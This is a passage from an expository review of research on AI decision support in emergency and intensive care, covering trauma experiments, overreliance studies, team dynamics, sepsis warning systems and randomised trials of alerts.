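In textbook diagnosis, a doctor gathers the available information, lists possible explanations, weighs them and chooses one. When time is short and the patient's condition is changing, clinicians rely more on intuition, which is faster, as Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*.

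The psychologist Gary Klein called the expert version of this process recognition-primed decision making. An expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind a likely cause and a usual response. They then imagine carrying out that response in this case. If it seems likely to work, they go ahead without comparing it with alternatives. If not, they adjust it or try the next plan that comes to mind.

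Suppose a ventilated patient's blood pressure and oxygen level suddenly fall, and one side of the chest has stopped moving. An experienced intensivist may recognise that air has become trapped under pressure around a lung, which can kill within minutes. The usual response is to let the air out with a needle. The intensivist considers whether anything about this patient makes that a bad idea, then inserts the needle and watches the blood pressure.

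This works well for people who have seen many similar cases, particularly when the patient's response soon shows whether they were right. But once clinicians have an explanation, they may look only for evidence that supports it. They also form explanations early. Wolf and colleagues cite a study in which emergency physicians made 77% of their tentative diagnoses during or before their first encounter with the patient.

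A doctor who gets AI advice after that point has to reconsider a question that already seems settled. Advice from people can also come too late. In Wolf and colleagues' own simulation of an operating-room emergency, the phone call to a senior doctor did not influence the diagnosis in five of six teams working without decision support. The anaesthetists had already made up their minds and used the call to explain why. Clinicians can therefore ignore late advice for reasons other than distrust of AI.

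### Trauma decisions against the clock

The most detailed experiment on AI advice under time pressure, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), concerns injured children in emergency departments. The researchers recruited 35 clinicians from six US health systems: 20 from surgery, ten from emergency medicine and five from critical care. They excluded one critical care doctor's decisions because the videos had not played properly.

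Each participant worked alone at a computer on 12 cases adapted from real patients. For each case, they listened to a report of about 90 seconds and had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. They had until 30 seconds after the report ended, and a countdown clock showed the time left. The researchers chose cases in which the decision about blood, brain surgery or both was finely balanced, and they analysed the 816 decisions about these two treatments.

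In three cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, a display organised the information as they heard it, marking abnormal results and changes in vital signs. In the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy.

The overall accuracy figures below come from Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, and the other figures come from the paper.

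| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when they settled on an answer during the report | Correct when they settled on it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55.8% | 56% | 55% |
| Organised information | 56.3% | 55% | 65% |
| Information plus recommendations | 64.4% | 64% | 68% |

Participants did significantly better with both information and recommendations from the AI than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone made no significant difference. AI support also did not significantly change the share of the allowed time that people took to decide, though the time limit allowed little extra time.

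The experiment does not establish that the recommendations caused the improvement. Accuracy with recommendations was not significantly higher than with information alone (p = 0.15). The timing also raises doubt, because the recommendations appeared only after the report and could not have helped with answers that participants had already settled on. Yet those answers were right 64% of the time, about eight points more often than in the other two conditions. A small part of this gap arises because participants later corrected some wrong answers, which removed those answers from the group. Differences between the cases, or chance, may explain the rest.

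Participants had often decided before the advice came. They gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs, but before hearing the physical examination findings. They changed only 11% of their first answers. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

### What happened when the advice was wrong

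Each participant was due to get nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The wrong advice did little damage, causing at most eight errors. In 31 decisions, a participant had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and the participant abandoned that answer in only two of them. In another six decisions, participants gave a wrong first answer after seeing wrong advice.

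Participants also often ignored correct advice. In 66 decisions, they had already chosen a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared, and they kept that answer in 51 of them. Underreliance was therefore a bigger problem than overreliance in this experiment.

Overall, participants were right in 65% of the decisions where they saw correct advice and 51% of those where they saw wrong advice. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect from the advice being correct or wrong, but their analysis included people who had moved on before seeing it. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that wrong advice doesn't mislead clinicians who see it.

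### Some wanted recommendations and others did not

Afterwards, 18 of the 35 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found disagreement useful even when the AI was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found disagreement "discomfiting", and trusted colleagues more because their training was familiar. The researchers had warned participants that the system could make mistakes, but had not told them how accurate it was or how it was developed, so ignoring it was a reasonable choice for someone who was already confident.

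In an earlier survey at one children's hospital, 17 of 19 physicians wanted a system to recommend treatments. One interviewee said that a label such as "medium risk" did not make clear whether the system was recommending the treatment. Doctors with a few seconds to look at a screen may reasonably prefer a plain answer, even though many staff trust AI less for very sick patients.

Participants had fewer concerns about the organised information, which one called "pretty objective". But a display can mislead by what it emphasises or leaves out. This display marked measurements as normal or abnormal without showing which important ones were missing. A doctor could see reassuring results and overlook that nobody had yet examined the abdomen.

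The experiment included decisions from only four critical care doctors, so it provides little evidence about intensivists in particular. Participants didn't have to listen to a nurse or watch a real patient while reading the display, so clinicians in a busy resuscitation room would probably have even less attention for it.

### Overreliance in the laboratory

Members of the public behaved differently when AI advice came at the start. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online, who were not clinicians, to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Each puzzle showed an alien's symptoms and the rules for treating them, so participants needed logic but no medical knowledge.

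The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short reason that people could check against the rules. The researchers counted it as overreliance whenever a participant gave the same inferior or wrong answer as the AI.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. The timers showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could go over it. Some participants saw the advice at once, and others only after giving a first answer. The table leaves out a group who saw a mixture of the two.

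| | Accuracy without / with timers | Seconds per puzzle without / with timers | Overreliance without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | n/a |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when the AI's advice came first. Yet accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without AI. Following the AI was a fairly good strategy for someone in a hurry, because it was usually right and half of its poor suggestions still earned partial credit. Overreliance would do far more harm if one of those suggestions were a lethal dose.

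People who gave their own answer first overrelied less on the AI under time pressure, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and were not significantly more accurate. That delay might be acceptable on a ward round. In an emergency, the faster method could be better if the AI's advice is good enough.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, the timers switched on and off every five minutes. Overreliance did not rise significantly under time pressure. Participants who had worked with the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden an effect. If clinicians do the same, habits from emergencies could affect how they use AI during quieter periods, but the experiment did not test this.

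The trauma clinicians mostly kept their own answers, while the people solving puzzles often took the AI's. Expertise probably explains some of this, since the puzzles were about treating aliens and no one had experience with that. It also matters whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two other laboratory studies, also without domain experts. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided before seeing the advice, and those with more time were more willing to accept it. People with little time seem to stick with whichever came first, their own judgement or the AI's.

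### An invented case of better decisions and later treatment

Even advice that improves decisions can do harm if it delays treatment. *Addressing Teamwork Delays during Life-Saving Interventions through an Activity Theory-Informed Analysis* cites evidence that each minute of delay raises mortality by 5% among patients who need massive blood transfusions. The following case is invented except for the 5% figure, taken here as a relative increase.

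Suppose 100 patients are bleeding so heavily that they need a massive transfusion. Without AI, the team recognises this at once in 80 patients and misses it at first in 20. Of the patients the team recognises and treats at once, 20% die, compared with 40% of those it misses at first. With AI advice, the team recognises 90 and misses 10, but waiting for the advice and discussing it may delay treatment for those 90.

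| | Recognised at once | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 80 | 24.0 |
| Advice, no delay | 90 | 22.0 |
| Advice, 1-minute delay | 90 | 22.9 |
| Advice, 2-minute delay | 90 | 23.8 |
| Advice, 3-minute delay | 90 | 24.8 |

The advice reduces deaths if it delays treatment by two minutes or less, but increases them if the delay reaches three. It helps only the ten patients the team would otherwise have missed, but the delay also affects the 80 patients the team would have treated correctly anyway. The team could avoid most of this harm by ordering blood for the obvious cases straight away and consulting the AI only about the others.

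### Careful diagnosis and a slower first response

Wolf and colleagues observed a similar tension in a simulation with 14 teams at a German teaching hospital. Each team had one anaesthetist and one nurse. The simulation was set in an operating room, not an ICU, and the simulated patient developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction that some anaesthetic gases can trigger.

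Half the teams could use a prototype called Cassandra. After someone entered a suspected diagnosis, a touchscreen above the patient showed the typical symptoms of that diagnosis, which of them were present, and six alternative diagnoses. A hidden researcher updated the screen, so the study tested the display, not a working AI system.

Teams took an average of 545 seconds to reach the final diagnosis with the prototype and 519 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the teams using the prototype ordered a blood gas test, which helps confirm the diagnosis, but some of the teams without it did not. The study cannot show which group diagnosed more accurately, because each simulation continued until the team ordered the drug for malignant hyperthermia.

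Teams without the prototype often guessed the cause early and quickly turned off the anaesthetic gas. Teams with the prototype tended to consider the alternatives first and turned off the gas later. Switching to a different anaesthetic had little downside even if the guess was wrong, so it made sense to act before being certain. Wolf and colleagues based the finding that teams with the prototype acted later on their analysis of the videos, and did not report how long the delay was.

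Nurses also took a more active part when teams used the prototype. They entered diagnoses, checked symptoms and argued for a decision, whereas without it they often listened while the anaesthetist talked to a senior doctor on the phone. In one team, the anaesthetist hesitated to commit to the diagnosis until the nurse counted the confirmed symptoms aloud. Nurses reported a significantly lower workload with the prototype, but anaesthetists did not.

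### Who acts and who decides

The person who makes the decisions in an emergency may not be the one who examines or treats the patient. At the children's hospital where Mastrianni and colleagues designed their trauma display, a senior surgical trainee and an emergency physician lead the team together. A junior surgeon examines the child, while nurses measure vital signs and insert intravenous lines. Trauma leaders typically stand at the foot of the bed and rely on what others report. A more senior surgeon may join them if the injuries are severe.

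Control can move between people during a single emergency. In *Beyond Decision Making*, Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025) examined videos of 12 paediatric trauma resuscitations and reanalysed 27 interviews with trauma team members. They identified shifts in agency, or who or what could influence events, and argue that designers need to support collaboration as well as individual decisions. They also suggest that AI, like clinical guidelines before it, may influence how clinicians train and what they learn to notice in a patient.

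This evidence comes from real emergencies, but not from ICU teams using AI. In the interviews, clinicians talked about decision support they imagined. A recommendation on a shared screen could plausibly shift control further. For example, a nurse might start preparing blood as soon as the screen recommended it, before either leader had decided. That could save time if the recommendation was right, but each leader might assume the other had given the order.

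### Who knows what, and who speaks up

In a good team, people know which colleague to ask about a particular problem. Psychologists call this shared knowledge of who knows what a transactive memory system. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) studied how ICU teams used an AI system as one of their sources of knowledge.

Researchers observed 180 doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four at a Swiss teaching hospital. Each team treated a simulated patient with a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock. The AI "agent" was a ventilator that adapted its settings to the patient, and all participants had worked with it for at least six months. It provided data about the patient's breathing but did not suggest diagnoses, and the teams could have solved the cases without consulting it.

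The researchers recorded when people sought knowledge from the ventilator or a colleague, proposed a new hypothesis, or spoke up with information that contradicted what the team was saying or doing. Intensive care specialists used checklists to score each team's clinical performance, and the researchers compared the higher-scoring half of the teams with the lower-scoring half.

The better teams differed in what they did immediately after consulting the ventilator. They did not consult it significantly more often, nor did they speak up more often overall. In the table, a score above 1.96 means that one behaviour followed another significantly more often than expected, and a score below −1.96 means significantly less often.

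| Sequence of behaviour | Better teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the ventilator, then propose a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consult the ventilator, then speak up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consult a colleague, then propose a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consult a colleague, then speak up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when they can point to information from a machine. That would help in a hierarchy where a nurse hesitates to contradict a doctor. But members of the higher-performing teams may have understood the ventilator's data better and so had more to say about it. The study was observational, so it cannot show that consulting the ventilator improved a team's performance.

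The difference in speaking up is more convincing than the difference in new hypotheses, where the gap between 3.01 and 1.55 could be due to chance. Consulting colleagues may have scored negatively because the analysis looked only at the next recorded behaviour, and a question to a colleague usually leads to an answer or another question before anyone proposes something new.

### Four breakdowns in teamwork

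These studies point to four ways AI support could fail a team with little time, but no study documents an AI tool causing one of these failures in a real ICU emergency.

| Breakdown | Evidence from real ICUs | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Late data entry | Doctors pieced together scattered records, but not in an emergency with AI | Inferred from how trauma teams work |
| Split attention | Nurses looked little at a ventilator's automation panels during ordinary care | Observed in an operating-room simulation |
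| Unvoiced doubt | No direct evidence with AI | Observed in simulations |
| Unclear lead | No direct evidence with AI | Inferred from real trauma care, where control shifted between people |

Late data entry can leave AI advice out of date. If nobody is free to chart a vasopressor, the system may recommend one that the patient is already getting. In the trauma experiment, the display showed each finding as soon as the speaker mentioned it, which would be hard to do in a noisy room. *Artificial intelligence documentation in trauma resuscitation* (2026) points out that people in a resuscitation speak in fragments and talk over one another, which could make it hard for software to write notes from their conversations.

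A team can focus on the wrong task even when its data are current. The teams using Cassandra concentrated on the diagnosis and were slower to turn off the gas. Wolf and colleagues also cite research on an aid for hospital resuscitation that kept leaders focused on life support when they should have been looking for the cause of the cardiac arrest. The eye-tracking study of Zurich nurses is the closest evidence from a real ICU, but it did not link where the nurses looked to any harm. Zellner, Sarcevic and colleagues designed alerts that warn trauma teams about delays and tested them with clinicians in video-guided simulations. Such alerts might help a team that has lost track of time, but they also give the team something else to look at, and repeated alerts cause other problems.

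AI could make it easier or harder to voice a doubt. In one of Wolf and colleagues' teams without the prototype, the anaesthetist suggested a diagnosis and invited the nurse to respond, but the nurse never did. The nurse who counted symptoms on the screen had something concrete to point to. But a surgical resident in the trauma experiment expected to be more afraid to go against AI advice in a real emergency, because the resident assumed the system had learned from the best standard of care. Speaking up does not always protect the patient. In the Imperial simulation, a nurse following a script persuaded two doctors to let unsafe advice through.

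Leadership could become unclear if team members disagree about a recommendation they can all see. Some clinicians in the trauma experiment worried that ignoring the AI would make colleagues distrust them. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* describes an imaginary surgical team in 2030 that is split over an AI system's suggestion. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, nurses became more involved, but the anaesthetist still made the decision. Those teams had only two people, one of whom was the obvious leader. A trauma team with two leaders could have more trouble if only one wanted to follow the AI.

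## What happens when AI warnings reach a working hospital?

Early warning systems often get hospital staff to test and treat patients sooner, but there is less evidence that they save lives. Their effect depends largely on how many alerts are false, who receives them and what that person can do next. Most of the studies took place on general wards or in emergency departments. A ward patient may go hours between checks, so staff are more likely to learn something new from an alert there than in an ICU, where a nurse is often at the bedside.

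### From risk score to treatment

TREWS, the sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins, shows that many steps lie between a risk score and a treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of TREWS in the emergency department, wards and ICU of a 285-bed community hospital.

Suppose Heather Thompson were a patient there. TREWS updates her estimated risk of sepsis as new measurements enter her record. It alerts staff only when her score has passed the threshold and her record also shows a sign of organ dysfunction, such as her low blood pressure. The alert comes with a page that lists the measurements behind it and stars the most important ones. The nurse completes an assessment, and the doctor confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives. Liver failure could also explain Thompson's blood pressure,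 so a careful doctor might well pause it. Her treatment changes only if the doctor acts, for example by ordering antibiotics from the same page.

A children's ICU in Michigan added another check. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a first alert that is deliberately oversensitive. It adds points for changes such as a heart rate 20% above or below the child's baseline, using vital signs entered by a nurse or respiratory therapist. A second screen follows, then a brief team meeting at the bedside. Frequent false alarms are tolerable at the first stage because the alert does not lead directly to a treatment decision, but somebody still has to do the second screen.

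### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone. Neither figure gives the chance that an alert is correct, which also depends on how common the condition is:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

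Suppose 100 of a hospital's 5,000 patients (2%) develop sepsis. This rate is realistic, since clinicians using TREWS confirmed sepsis in slightly more than 2% of the hospital stays and visits it screened. The first model in the table is invented. The other two have the sensitivity and specificity of published sepsis models described in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, though their developers tested them on different patients.

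| Model | Sepsis patients flagged | Sepsis patients missed | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 90 | 10 | 490 | 16% |
| 90% sensitivity, 64% specificity | 90 | 10 | 1,764 | 5% |
| 26% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 26 | 74 | 98 | 21% |

Five of every six alerts from the first model are false, even though the model sounds accurate. There are 49 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alerts than there are sepsis cases. Raising the threshold reduces the share of false alerts only slightly. The third model misses three-quarters of sepsis cases, and about four in five of its alerts are still false.

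A larger share of alerts would be correct in a unit where sepsis is common. If 1,000 of the 5,000 patients had it, the first model would flag 900 of them and raise 400 false alerts, so 69% of its alerts would be correct. But a model would probably lose specificity in an ICU, where patients have fast heart rates and low blood pressure for many reasons besides sepsis.

These figures count each patient once, but a working system checks the same patient repeatedly. If a model wrongly flagged a patient in 1% of hourly checks, and each check were independent, it would flag 38% of patients without sepsis at least once in two days. Real checks are not independent, because a patient who looks septic at noon usually still does at one o'clock. The hospital would therefore falsely flag fewer than 38% of these patients, but get more repeated alerts about each one it flagged.

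Alert fatigue is a fairly reasonable response to this. A nurse who answered ten alerts from the second model would have a 61% chance of finding no sepsis. Even a correct alert may be useless, because the patient may already be on antibiotics. But a nurse who has learned to click past alerts will also click past the one worth answering, because it looks like the others.

### What made TREWS feel like a partner

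TREWS did better than one might expect from this arithmetic. Over two years in five hospitals, it screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts, about nine per hospital per day. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues contrast this with typical systems, whose users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital employs dedicated staff. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. They made that judgment after seeing the alert, so the 38% could be too high if the alert swayed them.

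Between October 2018 and April 2019, the researchers interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. Eight of the 20 worked in critical care. All of them preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced. One physician recalled that the old alert kept prompting for another lactate test, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

Staff described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes". It eased the strain of monitoring so much data, and in the emergency department it helped them decide which patient to see next. They could dismiss an alert, ask the developers about it and get the sensitivity adjusted for their patients. Hardly any of this required understanding the model. Some interviewees wrongly believed it checked fixed thresholds, and they didn't think knowing its reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions.

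The clinicians distrusted TREWS on matters that required seeing the patient. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," said an emergency physician. Several worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, or that regulators would use such tools to impose standard treatment on patients who did not need it. They also doubted alerts that came before symptoms. The developers had responded to such feedback by making TREWS wait for organ dysfunction. This gave doctors something to verify but reduced the warning time.

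Physicians insisted that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not influence their judgement. The dosing experiments give some reason to doubt this, since advice can influence people who think they have rejected it. The team that interviewed the physicians also included the system's developers, and people who had given up on TREWS may have been less willing to take part.

### Did acting on the alert save lives?

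Adams and colleagues (2022) compared 6,877 patients with sepsis and linked responding to a TREWS alert within three hours to mortality 3.3 percentage points lower. Staff chose which alerts to act on, so Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) treat the result as an association in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. A doctor may confirm an obvious case of sepsis at once but hesitate over someone like Heather Thompson, whose liver could be failing. If patients like her die more often, prompt confirmation will appear to reduce mortality even if it has no effect.

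*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a ward study from January 2026, has a more serious version of this problem. It covers 2,906 patients whom software had flagged as at high risk of cardiac arrest. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and about 15 of these patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 of the other 1,497 (2.07%). But if a patient's heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had come, the study counted that patient among those staff had not reassessed. It would therefore show some benefit even if reassessment did not help. The three-hour window in the TREWS study leaves much less room for this error.

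Randomising who gets the alerts avoids both problems. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial of such alerts in several hospitals. The researchers' affiliations include VUNO, a Korean company that makes medical AI.

### The Epic model and what it had learned

In the 2021 validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, staff would get 33 correct alerts and 242 false ones for every 100 patients with sepsis.

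Later work suggests why even the correct alerts were of limited use. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. This fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures probably measure how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it, for which guessing would give 50%. If so, they don't conflict with the 33%, and the model did little better than guessing until a doctor had already become suspicious. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which it attributes partly to workload.

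Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the 2021 figures describe an older version. Local training could help with differences between hospitals, but it would not by itself stop a model from learning to base its predictions on doctors' orders, because local records include those orders too.

The commentary attributes much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensivists who helped design it. That may be right, but TREWS's record is hard to compare with Epic's because Epic's poor figures came from outsiders, while most of the figures for TREWS came from its own developers.

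### Nurses between the model and the doctor

Some hospitals deal with false alerts by having a nurse review them first. Kaiser Permanente did this in California with its Advance Alert Monitor, which scores ward patients every hour. Nurses working remotely reviewed the records of flagged patients and passed their findings to rapid-response teams, who treat deteriorating patients outside the ICU. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) compared hospitals where the system was running with hospitals that did not have it yet, excluding ICU patients. Among 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system after adjustment (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals were not randomised, but individual clinicians did not choose which patients fell into which group.

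Suppose such a nurse screens the alerts from the first model in the table above, dismissing 80% of the false ones and passing on 90% of the correct ones. The ward then gets 179 alerts instead of 580, and 45% of them are correct instead of 16%. But nine more patients with sepsis go unreported, and the nurse has to read all 580 records. At three minutes each, that takes 29 hours, which a study of the ward staff alone would not count.

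Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital, depended on similar work. Rapid-response nurses watched its risk scores and phoned doctors in the emergency department about patients who might have sepsis. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied its introduction, found that the nurses looked through the patient's record before calling, chose a moment when the doctor could listen, and tactfully raised a diagnosis the doctor had not asked about. The software did none of this, but a doctor who got a blunt call at a bad moment might well have stopped listening.

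Taj and colleagues describe an emergency department trial with 598 patients in which the system alerted a pharmacist as well as the treating team. With the alerts, patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the prediction and how much from the pharmacist, who can prepare the drug without waiting for someone else to notice the alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes another randomised trial, in a Thai emergency department, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with machine-learning alerts and about 60% without them.

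### Three large randomised trials

Researchers have also tested warnings in much larger trials that measured deaths.

| Trial | Where | What staff saw | Deaths with and without | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | 74 units in two US health systems, some of them ICUs | Risk score based on nurses' charting | 0.55% and 0.95% | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| SCREEN | Wards in five Saudi hospitals | Rule-based sepsis alert, not AI | 3.2% and 3.1% | Risk ratio 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
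| AI-ECG | Hospital patients in Taiwan | Alert that a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death | 3.6% and 4.3% | Hazard ratio 0.69 in the high-risk group |

CONCERN has the most impressive result, with one death avoided for every 250 patients by NEJM Journal Watch's calculation. The model relies more on how nurses chart than on the measurements they record. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual times, and adds comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that other staff rarely read those comments, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before the vital signs change. CONCERN turns this charting pattern into a green, yellow or red score that the whole team can see.

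CONCERN and the Epic model both detect clinicians' suspicions. The Epic model's alerts are useless to a doctor who already suspects the problem, but CONCERN's may be useful because they pass on the nurse's suspicions to the doctor. On this reading, the CONCERN trial is evidence for better communication between professions at least as much as for better prediction.

Unanticipated transfers to the ICU became more common in the trial, although its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed them among the outcomes it aimed to reduce. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, argue that more transfers can be a good sign if staff are recognising deterioration earlier, which fits the lower death rate. They also report a 2026 correction, after which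 the reduction in length of stay is only about 4%.

SCREEN is harder to interpret. Its alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The alert first ran silently on every ward, then the investigators switched it on for groups of wards in random order. Periods with the alert on therefore tended to come later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. According to Critical Care Reviews, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission when the alert was on, compared with 5.2% when it was off. The raw death rates were almost identical, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment for the period and other differences. The adjustment is legitimate because the later patients were probably sicker, but the result depends on how well the statistical model removed the effects of the pandemic.

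The trial is more informative about what staff did. When the alert was visible, nurses and doctors each acknowledged it for just over 70% of the patients who triggered it, but only 14% of those patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% when the alert was silent, and 14% received intravenous fluids, compared with 7%. Many acknowledgements evidently led to no further action, which may have been correct, because about one in seven of all patients triggered the alert. There were also signs of harm, as emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest, new dialysis and *Clostridioides difficile* (a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on) were all more common with the visible alert. The infection is the easiest of these to connect to the alert, because more of the flagged patients received new antibiotics when it was visible (81% against 72%).

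The AI-ECG trial measured deaths within 90 days among 15,965 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the model had rated as high-risk, as expected if the alert worked. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* gives cardiac death rates in that group of 0.2% with the alert and 2.4% without it. A twelvefold reduction is hard to believe from a warning alone, and several of the investigators had a financial interest in the system. A later trial used a similar method to look for weak heart function in hospital patients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% died with the alert and 4.5% without it. Doctors ordered heart scans for about 17% of patients in each group, so the alert had little opportunity to affect survival.

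### Why the pooled evidence looks worse

Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of warning systems outside ICUs and found no clear effect on deaths. For predictive models, the odds ratio was 1.22 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. The main analysis excluded the three trials above because of their settings, designs or outcome measures.

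The estimate for predictive models rests on two trials. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) reports that sending alerts to a rapid-response team did not reduce deaths or ICU transfers, though patients went home about a day earlier. CoMET (2026) tested a risk display that was switched on for some beds and off for others. Staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display, perhaps because they found it useful. This made the display look less effective than it was.

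Of these trials, only CONCERN included ICUs. Fewer than 1% of its patients died, so most must have been far less ill than a typical ICU patient. Intensivists deciding whether to buy a warning system so far have little randomised evidence about patients like theirs.

### Who does the extra work?

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, describes a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse who is a composite of real nurses. An alert from a remote nurse pulls her away from one patient to another who might fall. Later she checks AI-written summaries for errors. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Wells and Park, who drew partly on focus groups with nurses, conclude that hospitals are adding these tools hastily and at considerable risk to nurses and patients.

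The institute campaigns against the power of AI companies, and a composite character cannot show how common such shifts are. But the complaint about checking is credible, because nurses in Zurich and Istanbul made much the same complaint to researchers who were not part of such a campaign.

CONCERN's lead researcher, Sarah Rossetti, gives a more positive account in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. She credits CONCERN's success to nurses' expertise and says the system makes their instincts visible to the whole team. Nurses who used TREWS also said it helped them get patients seen sooner. These accounts are compatible with Susan's, because a tool can save lives on average and still give nurses more to read. A mortality figure would not measure that extra reading. Yin and colleagues want future trials to measure workload and the number of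 alerts as well as deaths.

Nurses would like AI to take over most of their documentation, but this could undermine CONCERN, the warning system with the best trial result. CONCERN works only because nurses decide for themselves when to check a patient and what to write down. If software charted every patient at the same regular intervals, the record would no longer reflect nurses' worry, and CONCERN would lose the signal it depends on.

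## Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

AI often makes clinicians more accurate, but a clinician with AI seldom does better than the better of the two alone. In most recent trials of language models, the AI alone scored higher than clinicians alone, and clinicians who used it scored in between. Most of this evidence comes from written cases, where clinicians can't gather information at the bedside.

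### Helping the clinician and beating both

Suppose a clinician diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, an AI system diagnoses 80, and the clinician using the AI diagnoses 76. The AI has helped the clinician, but complementarity would require the two together to do better than either alone, which here means at least 81 correct diagnoses.

Whether a clinician with AI can reach 81 depends partly on how often the two make the same mistakes. The table shows three possibilities, each with a clinician who is right 70 times and an AI that is right 80 times.

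| Errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only clinician right | Both wrong | Correct if the clinician always follows whoever is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shared | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Unrelated | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 94 |
| Mostly shared | 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 82 |

If the clinician and the AI make mostly the same errors, even a clinician who always knew when to follow the AI would be right about only two more patients than the AI alone.

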